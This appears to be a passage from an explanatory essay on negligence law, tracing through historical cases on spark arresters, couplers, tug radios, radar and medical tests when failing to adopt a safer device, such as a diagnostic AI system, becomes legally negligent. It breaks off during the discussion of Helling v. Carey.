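# When Failing to Use a Safer AI System Becomes Negligent

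## What must be shown to prove negligence?

Negligence is the branch of private law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. A driver who runs a red light can be liable, but so can someone who did nothing unusual except fail to take a precaution. Judges have occasionally held a business liable for lacking a safety device that most of its competitors also lacked. Similarly, a hospital or a haulage firm might lose a lawsuit because it relied on a person when an artificial intelligence (AI) system that was better at reading scans or driving was available.

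Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, misses a small tumour on a scan of a man's chest and reports that the scan is clear. The hospital could have bought, at reasonable cost, an AI system that would probably have marked the tumour. Another doctor finds the cancer eight months later, after it has spread, and the man sues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by one of England's most senior judges, used a very similar example in its 2026 statement on liability for AI, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary, *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*.

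The man has to prove four things. First, the radiologist owed him a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure him, which doctors owe to their patients. Second, she breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law expects in a given situation. Third, the breach caused the harm, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened without it. To prove this, he must show that an AI system would have flagged this particular tumour, that the radiologist would have acted on the flag, and that treatment would have worked better eight months earlier. Fourth, he suffered actual damage. If a colleague had caught the tumour the next morning, the radiologist would not have been liable for her carelessness.

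In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a woman had asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia. Dr Khan led her to believe that she did not, although the tests showed only that she did not have the disease herself. Her son was born with haemophilia and, unrelatedly, with autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, so the mistake was a factual cause of the costs of both conditions. But the UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable only for the costs of the haemophilia, because that was the risk the woman had asked about. This limit does not affect the patient with the missed tumour, because the radiologist was looking for cancer. His difficulty is in proving breach and, later, causation.

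### The reasonable person and the customs of a trade

Courts judge breach by what a reasonable person would have done, and it matters little whether the defendant was doing his honest best. In the classic English case, *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him over five weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned down two cottages. The court held him to the caution of a prudent man, regardless of how dangerous he had thought the haystack was.

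The legal scholar Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives two reasons for this objective test. It lets people rely on a baseline of conduct from strangers, and it spares courts the impossible task of fitting a separate standard to each defendant's psychology. The law relaxes the test for children and raises it for anyone who knows more than the ordinary person. The rule on greater knowledge could matter a good deal for AI. A radiologist who had read the trials of a scan-reading system, and knew roughly how many tumours she would miss without it, would probably be in a weaker legal position than a colleague who had never heard of it, unless the colleague ought to have known about it.

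To decide what a reasonable person would have done, a jury would naturally look to custom, which is what most people in a trade or profession do. The law can treat custom as evidence, which the jury weighs and may reject, or as the measure of care, in which case anyone who followed custom has met the standard.

In American law, the usual practice of an ordinary trade is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle whether someone was negligent. In 1899 a railway brakeman in Big Sandy, Texas, obeyed an order to climb onto freight cars whose roofs were covered in ice. The engine stopped suddenly, his trouser leg caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railway argued that its liability should depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual and ordinary way. Justice Holmes (1903) rejected this argument in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*: "What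 usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. Although freight trains ordinarily bump and jerk, a jury could still find that a crew who knew a man was standing on an icy roof had a duty to stop gently.

Whether custom sets the standard of care or is only evidence of it can decide a case before the court examines the AI. If hardly any hospital uses a scan-reading system and custom sets the standard, a patient who sues a hospital for not using it loses. If custom is only evidence, he can argue that all the hospitals are behind the times. Cargo owners made a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, an American tugboat case cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), where going without a working radio was a breach even though it was common practice.

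### Why professionals answer to their peers

Courts usually apply a more protective test, the professional standard, to doctors, lawyers and other professionals, judging them mainly by what competent members of their profession do. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of how physicians view the legal risks of an AI tool, states that physicians in the United States must deliver treatment that meets the profession's established standards. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without relaxant drugs and without holding him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The hospital won because a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper is not negligent, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

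Courts defer to professional custom mainly because judges and jurors can picture a careful driver but not a careful reading of a chest scan. Berz adds that a custom rule makes facts easier to find, protects defendants from a judge's own biases and makes results more predictable. Its serious drawback is that a doctor who tries a better method risks having to pay damages when it goes wrong, while colleagues who keep to the old one have a complete defense. Applied strictly, the rule would let an entire profession reject a safer tool without ever losing a lawsuit over it.

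English law has a partial remedy. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a child who died after a doctor failed to intubate him, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a judge may reject professional opinion that has no logical basis. The doctor won that case too, and the judges thought they were only spelling out what "responsible" had always meant. But the ruling means that experts who defend reading scans without AI, however many there are, must have weighed its risks and benefits against the alternative. What counts as responsible also changes over time, so a radiologist who reads scans unaided could meet the standard one year and fall short of it a few years later without changing her practice.

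Courts generally do not defer to a haulage firm's customs in this way, but treat them only as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Claims over AI in driving and claims over AI in medicine therefore start from different rules, even where the evidence for the two systems is equally good.

### The Hand formula

Once custom is only evidence, a court needs some other way to decide whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution. The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour, while the attendant who should have been aboard to call for help had been ashore since the previous afternoon. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things, and put them in algebra:

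B < P × L

Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), meaning how serious the injury will be if the accident happens.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that P and L change with circumstances, so that a threatening storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger. The burden he weighed against them included more than money, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and the man had to be able to go ashore sometimes. Hand decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, which left the owner bearing a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, and he thought that if the harbour had a custom on the point, it might well control, so his formula did not fully displace custom.

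For the missed tumour, B would include the price of the software, the training, the extra minutes each scan takes and the work of following up false alarms. P is the chance that a radiologist working alone overlooks a tumour, and L is the harm of a late diagnosis. An AI system that also misses some tumours removes only part of P × L, so only that part should be compared with B.

Berz doubts that the economic calculation can be done at all, because many AI systems are opaque and nobody can estimate the risk for an individual patient without access to the data and thresholds behind an output. This objection seems stronger for a doctor deciding whether to trust one surprising result than for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system. The hospital needs to know how many tumours the system finds and misses across thousands of patients like its own, and a good trial can measure that without anyone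 examining how the software works.

English courts weigh the same considerations without the formula. They look at the size of the risk, the seriousness of the possible harm, the burden of precautions and the social usefulness of the defendant's activity. Berz says Hand's algebra makes this weighing explicit but has never been part of English doctrine. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), a case from the neighbouring law on dangerous premises, a young man was badly injured when he dived into the shallow water of a lake in a public park. The Court of Appeal thought the council had to prevent a foreseeable risk. The House of Lords disagreed, and balanced the risk against the social value of the lake and the cost of preventive measures, as Mondaq's *House of Lords reviews duty of occupiers* explains. In a medical case, the profession's experts do this weighing and the judge checks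 that they have done it sensibly.

### Using, following and delegating

"The radiologist should have used the AI" can mean several things, and much of the argument about AI and negligence goes wrong because people confuse these meanings.

A duty to use an AI system requires having it available and consulting it. A hospital under this duty would run every chest scan through the software, and the radiologist could still disagree with the result. A haulage firm would fit its lorries with a system that warns drivers of pedestrians, and the drivers would leave it switched on.

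A duty to follow requires a person to act on the system's output unless there is a good reason not to. If the software marks a spot on the lung, the radiologist must arrange further tests or be able to say why the spot is harmless, perhaps because it is an old scar that appears on earlier scans. If a fatigue monitor warns a lorry driver that he is falling asleep, he must pull over unless he can see that his sunglasses have caused a false alarm.

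A duty to delegate would require people to let the system decide for them. A hospital would have to let software clear normal scans without a radiologist seeing them. A taxi company would have to send a driverless car instead of one with a human driver.

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) draws a related distinction between systems that recommend an action and systems that take one, as self-driving cars do. Using a system and following its output both involve the first kind, while delegation involves the second. Berz distinguishes using from following by what the doctor needs to know. Before adopting a tool, she needs to know what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly. Before the law can expect her to follow a particular output, she also needs some way to see, in clinical terms, why the system produced it (interpretability).

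The burden also depends on the duty. For a duty to use the system, it is mostly money and time. For a duty to follow it, the burden includes biopsies on healthy patients after false alarms. For a duty to delegate to it, the burden includes every tumour that the radiologist would have caught and the machine misses. Evidence that easily justifies buying the software may therefore fall well short of justifying a requirement that doctors follow it, and proof that the hospital should have had the system does not establish whether a doctor should have overruled it.

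### Who might owe these duties

When the complaint is that no AI system was available, the natural defendant is the hospital, because a radiologist cannot consult software that her hospital never bought. If she had the system on her screen and ignored it, the complaint starts with her. Lawyers distinguish three routes to liability, which *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) sets out: the individual doctor's own negligence, the hospital's responsibility for the people who work for it, and the manufacturer's responsibility for a defective product.

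An employer is liable for the negligence of its employees under a rule called vicarious liability. The rule does not cover an AI system's own mistakes, because the system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a legal wrong. English law fills part of this gap with duties that an organisation cannot pass on to others, including an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty in treating its patients (Mandagere, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). An NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run England's hospitals, therefore cannot escape a claim by blaming the company that built its diagnostic software. It can try to recover the money from the company afterwards, under its contract or a 1978 statute on sharing liability (Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026).

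Manufacturers more often face the opposite complaint, that someone used their system and it failed. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that a developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A manufacturer could also face a claim closer to non-use if it sold a car or scanner without a safety system it could have built in. English product liability law, which does not require proof of carelessness, fits software badly. Clyde & Co think a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but a chatbot might not.

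Individual doctors risk liability both for trusting a system that is wrong and for ignoring one that is right. Some worry that they may also have duties concerning the system itself. One physician in *It's still 100% on me* wanted to warn colleagues about a drug-recommendation tool's mistakes but was unsure what the law expected of someone who noticed them. The physician feared being held liable for the errors that had been missed.

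## How did courts decide when ships, trains and aircraft needed a new safety device?

In lawsuits about steam trains, American courts first worked out when a business must adopt a new safety device. Locomotives threw out sparks that set fire to cargo and trackside houses. Railways fitted engines with spark arresters, screens of wire netting that caught some of the sparks, and engineers kept improving them. Someone whose property had burned could therefore often point to a better device than the one on the engine that started the fire.

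### Spark arresters

In New York, Judge Folger (1870), in *Steinweg v. Erie Railway*, limited the duty to adopt safety devices to those already in successful use. Goods had burned on a moving train. Their owner's witness testified that some appliances made a locomotive consume its own sparks, while the railway's witness said that no known design could keep sparks from escaping. Nobody testified that the appliances were in practical use, but the trial judge told the jury that the railway had to adopt every device known to science.

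Folger held that this went too far. A railway was negligent if it did without "the best precautions in known practical use", but it did not have to try untested machines. Someone had to have built the device and put it into service, and practical men had to have had a chance to hear about it. A railway whose equipment was as good as any available was therefore unlikely to be found negligent. In *Frace v. New York, Lake Erie & Western Railroad*, Peckham (1894) noted that a trial judge had let jurors condemn a type of spark arrester even though all the evidence was that no known system was better.

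Courts also allowed a railway some time to fit a better device once it knew about one. Peter Flinn owned a wooden house in Albany, and after 1874 the nearest track ran about three and a half feet from it. Engines climbing the steep grade threw sparks onto the house. The roof caught fire repeatedly, tenants kept their windows shut, and after about 1880 Flinn could not rent the house at all. It burned down in August 1884. An engine design that emitted fewer sparks had been available for about four years by then, but the railway had converted only some of its freight engines.

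Earl (1894) found no negligence in *Flinn v. New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Co.*, with two judges dissenting. Flinn had offered no evidence of what converting the engines cost, how difficult it was, or how much faster the railway could have done it. A railway "must have time for trial and experiment", Earl wrote, and this one had about a thousand engines to convert while it kept its trains running. But in *Babcock v. Fitchburg Railroad* (1893), another New York case, the court had said that keeping old equipment could be evidence of negligence once a better method had been in general use for a reasonable time.

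### Automatic couplers

Railway workers used to join freight cars by standing between them and fitting a metal link by hand. If another car rolled into the line, it could crush them. Automatic couplers locked together without anyone going between the cars. A yard worker named Greenlee was coupling cars by hand at night in Asheville, North Carolina, when the cars collided and he lost an arm. A jury awarded him $1,500, and the railway appealed.

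In *Greenlee v. Southern Railway Co.*, Clark (1898) upheld the award and went further than the New York judges. He held that a railway was negligent per se, leaving a jury nothing to weigh, whenever a worker was hurt for lack of an automatic coupler. In 1892 the same court had said that railways should fit automatic couplers to passenger cars. It had not yet required them on freight cars because of the expense, but it had warned that it soon would.

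Clark thought that time had come by 1898. Congress had passed a law in 1893 requiring the couplers on all cars in interstate service by the start of 1898, and more than 60 per cent of freight cars had them by then. The federal railway regulator put the cost of fitting them at $18 a car, and reported that coupling and uncoupling cars had killed 229 railway workers and wounded 8,457 in the year to June 1896. This was in substance a comparison of the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, about half a century before Learned Hand expressed it as a formula. Clark added that poverty was no excuse for a railway, and that this one had in any case issued stocks and bonds worth $76,551 for every mile of its track.

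He read the casualty figures in the plaintiff's favor, assuming that all of these accidents happened on cars without automatic couplers and that the couplers would have prevented every one. The totals he quoted did not separate the two kinds of car. But even if the couplers had prevented only half the injuries, $18 a car would have looked cheap.

Clark's ruling also went beyond enforcing the Act of Congress. The case went to trial in the autumn of 1897, so Greenlee must have lost his arm before the statutory deadline. The regulator had since extended the deadline to 1900, but Clark said the extension spared railways only the Act's penalty, not their liability to injured workers. He treated a law that would soon require a device as a reason to think that a careful railway would already have it.

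The railway also argued that it had told Greenlee to couple cars with a stick and never with his hands, and that he had stayed in the job knowing that the cars lacked automatic couplers. Clark rejected both defences. If staying in the job excused the employer, he wrote, no railway would ever be liable for leaving out a life-saving device, because workers needed the wages. Justice Furches dissented. He had drafted his opinion, which ordered a new trial, as the opinion of the court, but the other judges changed their minds. He objected mainly to the jury instructions about how the accident had happened. He largely agreed with Clark about the couplers, and wrote that railways would soon have to adopt them or pay damages.

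### The radios of the *T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only harbour of refuge on that part of the coast. The wind rose the next morning and reached gale force by noon, when the tugs were near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank after its crew had got off safely. The owners of the coal sued the barge company, and both blamed the owner of the tugs.

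The trial and appeals courts both found the barges unfit for the voyage, and the barge company had to bear part of the loss. The *Northern 30* had been leaking a foot or more of water a day before she left port, and the *Northern 17* was so heavily loaded that her captain had protested. Both courts also agreed that the tug captains had handled the storm well enough once it hit, since turning back would have been at least as dangerous as going on. The claim against the tugs therefore depended on whether the captains should have sheltered at the breakwater the night before, and whether a working radio would have led them to do so.

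The government broadcast a weather forecast from Arlington, Virginia, twice a day. Four other tugs, the *Mars*, the *Waltham*, the *Menominee* and the *A.L. Walker*, had left the same stretch of coast on the same afternoon, also with three loaded barges each, and all four put into the breakwater on 8 March. Captain Miller of the *Mars* testified that he had heard by radio that the wind was turning easterly and would strengthen, and that he had also disliked the look of the weather. Captain Curtis of the *Waltham* had received three reports that day and Captain Powell of the *Menominee* two, but both admitted that seeing other tugs go in had influenced them. The captain of the *Walker* did not testify.

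Coxe (1931), the trial judge in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, concluded that none of these tugs would have stopped without the radio reports. The *Hooper*'s radio belonged to her captain and was practically useless before she sailed. The *Montrose*'s home-made set did not work properly. Captain Walton of the *Montrose* said that he "certainly would have gone" into the breakwater if he had received the same reports as the other captains. Captain Savage of the *Hooper* said he would "quite likely" have done so, though he later qualified the answer. A patient suing over a missing AI system will seldom have such direct proof that it would have changed what happened.

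No statute required tugs like these to carry a radio receiver, and Coxe based the duty on what other tugs did. Powell had put the share of coastal tugs with radios at 90 per cent. Coxe found that radio use amounted "almost to a universal practice", so he held that the owner had to supply working sets. Formally, he found the tugs unseaworthy, meaning not reasonably fit for the voyage, but he judged fitness by the equipment a careful owner would provide.

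The tug owner appealed and lost again, for different reasons. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios. "One line alone did it", he wrote, and the other owners relied on their crews, if they relied on anyone. He held that the owner needed to provide radios anyway. An adequate set cost little, was reasonably reliable if kept in repair, and gave the barges great protection, because twice a day the captain could hear forecasts based on far more information than he could gather himself. Tugs pulling heavy barges in a line half a mile long needed these forecasts more than other ships, since they could barely manoeuvre and could get into danger in weather that would be safe for sturdier vessels, and their captains could learn of some dangers "in no other way".

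Hand turned to the argument from custom only after all this. Reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must decide in the end what care requires, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He cited, among other authorities, the Supreme Court's decision in *Behymer*, the case of the brakeman on the icy freight cars. He then said that the tugs did not raise the problem of universal disregard, because some had radios and some did not. When a trade was divided, a court could at least say that those who had thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

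Hand was more cautious than Coxe about the effect of the forecasts. He doubted that the morning report alone would have persuaded the other captains to take shelter, and he gave more weight to the evening report, which went out about two hours before the tugs passed the breakwater. It predicted "fresh to strong" winds, where the morning report had said only that winds would increase. That was still far short of predicting a gale, but Hand reasoned that if four captains had sheltered on the milder report, the stronger one should have settled any doubts. He treated those four as impartial experts whose conduct confirmed their opinion. He discounted Captain Savage's answer because the lawyer's question had described the report as a "storm warning".

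Hand accepted that sound barges would probably have survived the gale. This did not excuse the tugs, because a captain should not expose his tow to every test that a sound vessel would pass. The captain has to leave a margin, which Hand called "a coefficient of prudence".

### Did Hand override a custom?

American courts still cited Hand's opinion as authority in 2005, and lawyers often use it to show that a whole industry can be negligent. In *The Path to the T.J. Hooper* (1992), the legal scholar Richard Epstein criticised the case as a weak foundation for overriding custom.

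The two opinions support much of this criticism. Coxe had found that nearly every coastal tug carried a radio, so the owner would have lost even under a rule that made custom the measure of care. Hand saw no custom either way, so in his view there was none to override. His sentence about precautions that everyone disregards was not necessary to the result, because no judge in the case had to decide whether a trade was negligent for unanimously rejecting a device.

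The two judges also counted different things. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who supplied one. Both accepted that many of the radios belonged to the captains. Coxe's account is not quite consistent, because he reported Powell's evidence that the company had equipped the *Menominee* but then listed her radio among the captains' personal property. His figure of 90 per cent was one captain's estimate, though that captain testified for the tug owner and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

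If captains usually brought their own radios, the owner of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had followed the usual practice, and ended up with one useless radio and one home-made one. Both judges required the owner to do more. On this reading, Hand did hold the owner to a higher standard than most of the trade kept, but the practice he rejected was leaving captains to supply radios, not going without them. Hospitals could face a similar dispute if most doctors consulted AI tools on their own phones but most hospitals had neither supplied the tools nor checked that they worked.

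Given Epstein's criticism, *The T.J. Hooper* supports a court that sides with the more careful part of a divided trade when the device is cheap and works, but it does not show that a court will require a device that nobody in the trade uses. The wider principle that custom is evidence of care but does not define it also rests on *Behymer*, and judges later applied that principle to a device that no airline in the country was using.

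### Weather radar in aircraft

On 29 August 1948 a Northwest Airlines plane flying from Chicago to Minneapolis entered a violent thunderstorm in Wisconsin. Its left wing tore off, and all 36 people on board died. The wing failed because repeated loads had caused a fatigue crack in one of its joints. Northwest sued the manufacturer, the Glenn L. Martin Company, for designing the joint badly. Martin argued that the airline was also at fault, for reasons that included not fitting the plane with radar that would have let the pilot steer around the storm. The trial judge let the jury consider the radar argument, and the jury found for Martin.

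In *Northwest Airlines, Inc. v. Glenn L. Martin Company*, Stewart (1955) ordered a new trial, partly because he found that the jury should not have considered the radar argument. No American airline had radar in operational use in August 1948, but that custom did not settle the point in Northwest's favor. Stewart, who also cited *Behymer*, held that it was only evidence of ordinary care and did not prove it.

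Northwest won the point because there was no evidence that anyone was selling a satisfactory radar set. The airline had spent several months in early 1948 studying the available sets. It found them trustworthy about 95 per cent of the time and likely to be dangerously misleading the rest. The screen was too dim to use in daylight, and the image made no sense to anyone who had not been watching it closely for the previous five minutes. All three experts who testified about airborne radar, including Martin's own witness, said that the sets available to airlines were unsatisfactory.

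Martin could show that military planes had used radar successfully, and that a government research project in 1946 and 1947 had found that planes with radar could avoid much of the turbulence in a storm. Stewart did not think this was enough, because success by the air force or a research team did not mean that an airline could buy a usable device. The project's own report had said that pilots still had no practical way to locate the dangerous parts of a storm. He suspected that the word "radar" had captured the imagination of the people arguing about it. Plaintiffs who rely on an AI system's results in a research hospital may face the same objection, that success there does not mean other hospitals could buy a usable system.

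Judge McAllister dissented. He thought there was some evidence that the equipment was available, and that the jury should have decided whether a careful airline would have used it despite its faults. His view has some merit, because Stewart did not compare the 5 per cent of misleading readings with how often pilots without radar flew into storms by mistake. Radar that sometimes misled pilots could still have been safer than no radar. But the other defects were serious. Pilots could not read the screen by day, so it would not have helped in this crash, which happened at about five in the afternoon in August.

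The airline's study was probably its best protection, because Northwest could say exactly what it had tested and why it had rejected it. That defence did not last long, however. In the year of the decision, Post (1955) reported in *Application of Airborne Radar to Airline Operations* that 5.5-centimetre radar gave an accurate picture of the weather and let pilots avoid a storm with little extra flying time. Stewart judged Northwest by what it could have bought in 1948. In the same opinion he approved the exclusion of evidence about how Martin had later strengthened the wing joint, because such hindsight does not show what care required at the time.

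### Radar on ships

Shipowners got radar earlier than airlines, and courts were slow to require it. By 1957, when the maritime lawyer Nicholas Healy reviewed the law in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council*, American, English and Canadian courts had decided about seventeen cases involving radar. No statute or regulation then required merchant ships to carry it. Healy thought courts might one day treat a ship without radar as unseaworthy, but he did not think they would yet.

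Courts expected crews that had radar to use it sensibly. In October 1945 the crew of the American army transport *Thomas Barry* saw a fog bank ahead and entered it 22 minutes later at full speed, 18 knots. The ship struck a fishing trawler, the *Medford*, which sank within minutes, and seven men died. The transport had a radar set and two trained operators, but nobody had switched the radar on. The court called this the most serious aspect of the case. An English court took a similar view of the *Esso Plymouth*, whose navigator knew he was approaching a bank of smoke but did not turn on the radar in time for it to warm up.

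The duty to use radar had limits. One court excused a captain who had switched off his set because interference made the screen hard to read. Another excused a ship that hit a vessel hidden in a patch of fog, because the weather had been clear and her navigator had no reason to suspect that anything was there. Judges did not assume that radar always helped. In one case, two ships with radar collided because their officers misread it, and the judge thought the accident would probably not have happened if neither ship had carried it.

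These rulings put an owner who bought the device in a worse legal position than one who did not. A captain who ran down a trawler in fog could be at fault for leaving his radar off, while a captain without radar could be at fault for his speed but not for the missing device. Shipowners therefore had a small reason to put off buying radar as long as courts refused to treat its absence as a fault.

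Courts were still refusing to require new safety devices in the 1960s. In December 1960 the cargo ship *Portland Trader* left the United States for Calcutta, carrying wheat for the Indian government. At two in the morning on 5 January, it struck a reef in the Sulu Sea, in the Philippines, and later ran aground on it. The ship had neither radar nor loran, a system for finding a ship's position from radio signals, although loran signals covered that sea. India sued the shipowner and relied heavily on *The T.J. Hooper*.

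Kilkenny (1962), in *President of India v. West Coast Steamship Company*, held that the ship was seaworthy and that her owner had not been negligent. Some companies used radar or loran, but most ships like this one, which carried cargo wherever a customer wanted it, had neither. He agreed with Hand that courts must set the standard in the end, but thought that radar on such ships was "still in a period of transition" and that its absence might well make them unseaworthy in the near future. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, adopted his opinion as its own in *President of India v. West Coast Steamship Company* (1964) and agreed that the captain's careless navigation was the only cause of the accident.

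Kilkenny and Hand both dealt with trades in which some vessels carried the device and others did not, but they reached opposite results. The best explanation is that the captains differed in what they could have done without the device. The tug captains had no other way to hear the forecast. The captain of the *Portland Trader* was following a recommended steamer route with the navigational aids sailors had always used, and the courts believed a careful man could have kept off the reef with them. Kilkenny saw radar and loran as additions to those aids, not replacements.

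Kilkenny's other main argument was weaker. He wrote that sailors had gone to sea for thousands of years without radar, but they had also done so without radio, and that did not help the owner of the *Hooper*. He did have support for reading that case narrowly. He noted that Wright (1953) had held, more than twenty years after *The T.J. Hooper*, that a tug was not unseaworthy merely because it lacked a radio. That case, *Hendry Corp. v. Aircraft Rescue Vessels*, involved two boats that broke away from their tug in a storm. Kilkenny also cited another 1932 opinion by Hand, which said that ships built well for their time could go on carrying cargo until they were plainly out of date.

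### The facts that moved the courts

Judges in these cases seldom relied on just one fact. Each of the five facts below counted against the party without the device in some cases and for it in others. That party was usually the defendant, but in the aircraft case it was the plaintiff, the airline Northwest.

| Fact | Helped to establish a duty | Helped the party without the device |
|---|---|---|
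| Price | Automatic couplers cost $18 a car; a tug's radio cost little | In 1892 couplers still seemed too expensive for freight cars |
| Reliability | Tug radios worked reasonably well if someone maintained them | Aircraft radar was dangerously misleading about 5 per cent of the time |
| Proof of benefit | Thousands of coupling injuries a year; four tugs that took shelter and came to no harm | Nobody had shown the spark-consuming engine in practical use; a careful captain could have avoided the reef without radar |
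| Availability | Tug owners could readily buy a suitable radio | No satisfactory aircraft radar was on sale in 1948 |
| Partial adoption | Over 60 per cent of freight cars had couplers; some or most tugs had radios | No American airline used radar in 1948; most cargo ships like the *Portland Trader* had none |

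## When did doctors and hospitals have to adopt a new test or monitor?

Doctors could often win a case by showing that other doctors did the same, a defense that was not enough for shipowners. Patients who sued over a missing test therefore had to overcome the profession's opinion of whether it was needed. A few succeeded, usually because the equipment was already available or because part of the profession had begun to call for it.

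### Professional opinion in England

The responsible body of medical opinion that protects a doctor under *Bolam* does not have to be a majority. Doctors could therefore go without a new test that most English hospitals had adopted without being liable, as long as respectable colleagues would still defend their decision.

*Bolitho* allows judges to examine that defence, but the case shows how lightly they do so. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup in January 1984. Twice in one afternoon he turned white and struggled to breathe. The ward sister called a doctor each time, but none came. At about 2.30 his airway closed and his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died.

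The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come. It argued that her visit would have made no difference, because she would not have put a breathing tube into his windpipe, the only thing that would have saved him. The court therefore had to decide whether a competent doctor could have chosen not to insert the tube. Distinguished experts disagreed. The trial judge thought the risk called for a tube but could not dismiss the opposing expert's view as illogical, so he ruled for the authority. The House of Lords upheld his decision.

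Jones (2002), an anaesthetist and barrister, found the result medically illogical in *Case analysis*. A blocked airway was an obvious and preventable danger. Jones thought the court should have asked whether the hospital had a safe system for a child at that risk, such as a bed in intensive care with a doctor close by. The court would then have focused on what the hospital had provided rather than on one doctor's hypothetical decision. What the hospital provided is also the issue when it has not bought a monitor.

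A patient did win on the *Bolitho* principle the following year. Ian Marriott fell downstairs in October 1984 and lost consciousness. The hospital X-rayed his skull, watched him overnight and sent him home the next afternoon, although he was unsteady and looked very ill. For a week he slept most of the day, had headaches and did not want to eat. His general practitioner, Dr Patel, then visited, found nothing abnormal in a neurological examination and recommended painkillers. Four days later Marriott collapsed. A CT scan, which uses X-rays to build a picture of the brain, showed a massive blood clot inside his skull. Surgeons removed it, but he remained severely disabled.

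In *Ian Leslie Marriott and Another v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's finding that Dr Patel was negligent. His expert said that a responsible body of doctors would have left the patient at home with the same advice. Marriott's expert said that a general practitioner could not rule out an injury inside the skull and should have sent him back to hospital. According to the law firm CMS's *Expert witness*, both sides agreed that Dr Patel's examination could not exclude a clot, while the hospital had equipment readily available that would have found one. Berz cites the case as one in which a small chance of serious harm made it logically indefensible not to refer the patient.

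The judges did not use Learned Hand's formula, but their reasoning fits it. The precaution was a trip to hospital and a scan, and the possible loss was death or lifelong disability, so even a small probability of that loss was enough to require the precaution.

Two facts limit how far later patients can rely on *Marriott*. CMS notes that the experts had described two individual approaches, not an established body of opinion, so Dr Patel's defence was weaker than a standard *Bolam* defence. The hospital also already had the equipment, so the case would be more useful to a patient whose radiologist ignored installed AI software than to one whose hospital had never bought any.

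English judges still reject professional opinion only "on rare occasions", according to Gatehouse Chambers in *Invitation to treat Supreme Court clarifies the professional practice test* (2023). They rely more on official guidance. According to Berz, a doctor who follows guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and medical technology for the NHS, ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable care. A doctor who departs from established protocols needs an explanation, or a court may infer negligence. A NICE recommendation could therefore change an English doctor's legal position well before every hospital had followed it.

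### The custom rule in the United States

American law gave doctors even more control. Prosser, the leading American writer on the subject, wrote that they had the privilege of "setting their own legal standards of conduct, merely by adopting their own practices". Peters (2024), a law professor who has studied the rule for decades, writes that scholars throughout the twentieth century believed medical custom set the standard of care.

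Courts apply the rule through expert witnesses. In New Jersey, for example, judges have for decades told jurors to compare a doctor with the knowledge and skill that the average physician normally has and uses. *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) explains that jurors usually cannot decide for themselves what good practice is and must rely on experts. A patient who sues over a missing test therefore needs a doctor to testify that the profession already used it. If it did not, no honest expert can say that it did, and the patient loses however cheap or useful the test was.

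### The glaucoma test in *Helling v. Carey*

In 1959 two ophthalmologists in Washington State, Dr Carey and Dr Laughlin, fitted Barbara Helling with contact lenses for short sight. She went back at least nine times between 1963 and September 1968, and they thought the lenses were causing her trouble. In October 1968 Dr Carey tested the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found that she had glaucoma, a disease in which the pressure gradually destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision.

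Glaucoma causes few symptoms until it has done extensive, irreversible damage. Dr Carey thought the patient had probably had the disease for ten years or more. A doctor could have tested for it quickly and harmlessly at any visit by placing an instrument against her eyeball.

Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40. Dr Carey explained that this was because two or three per cent of people over 40 had glaucoma, compared with about one in 25,000 or fewer of those under 40. The jury found for the doctors, as the custom rule more or less required.

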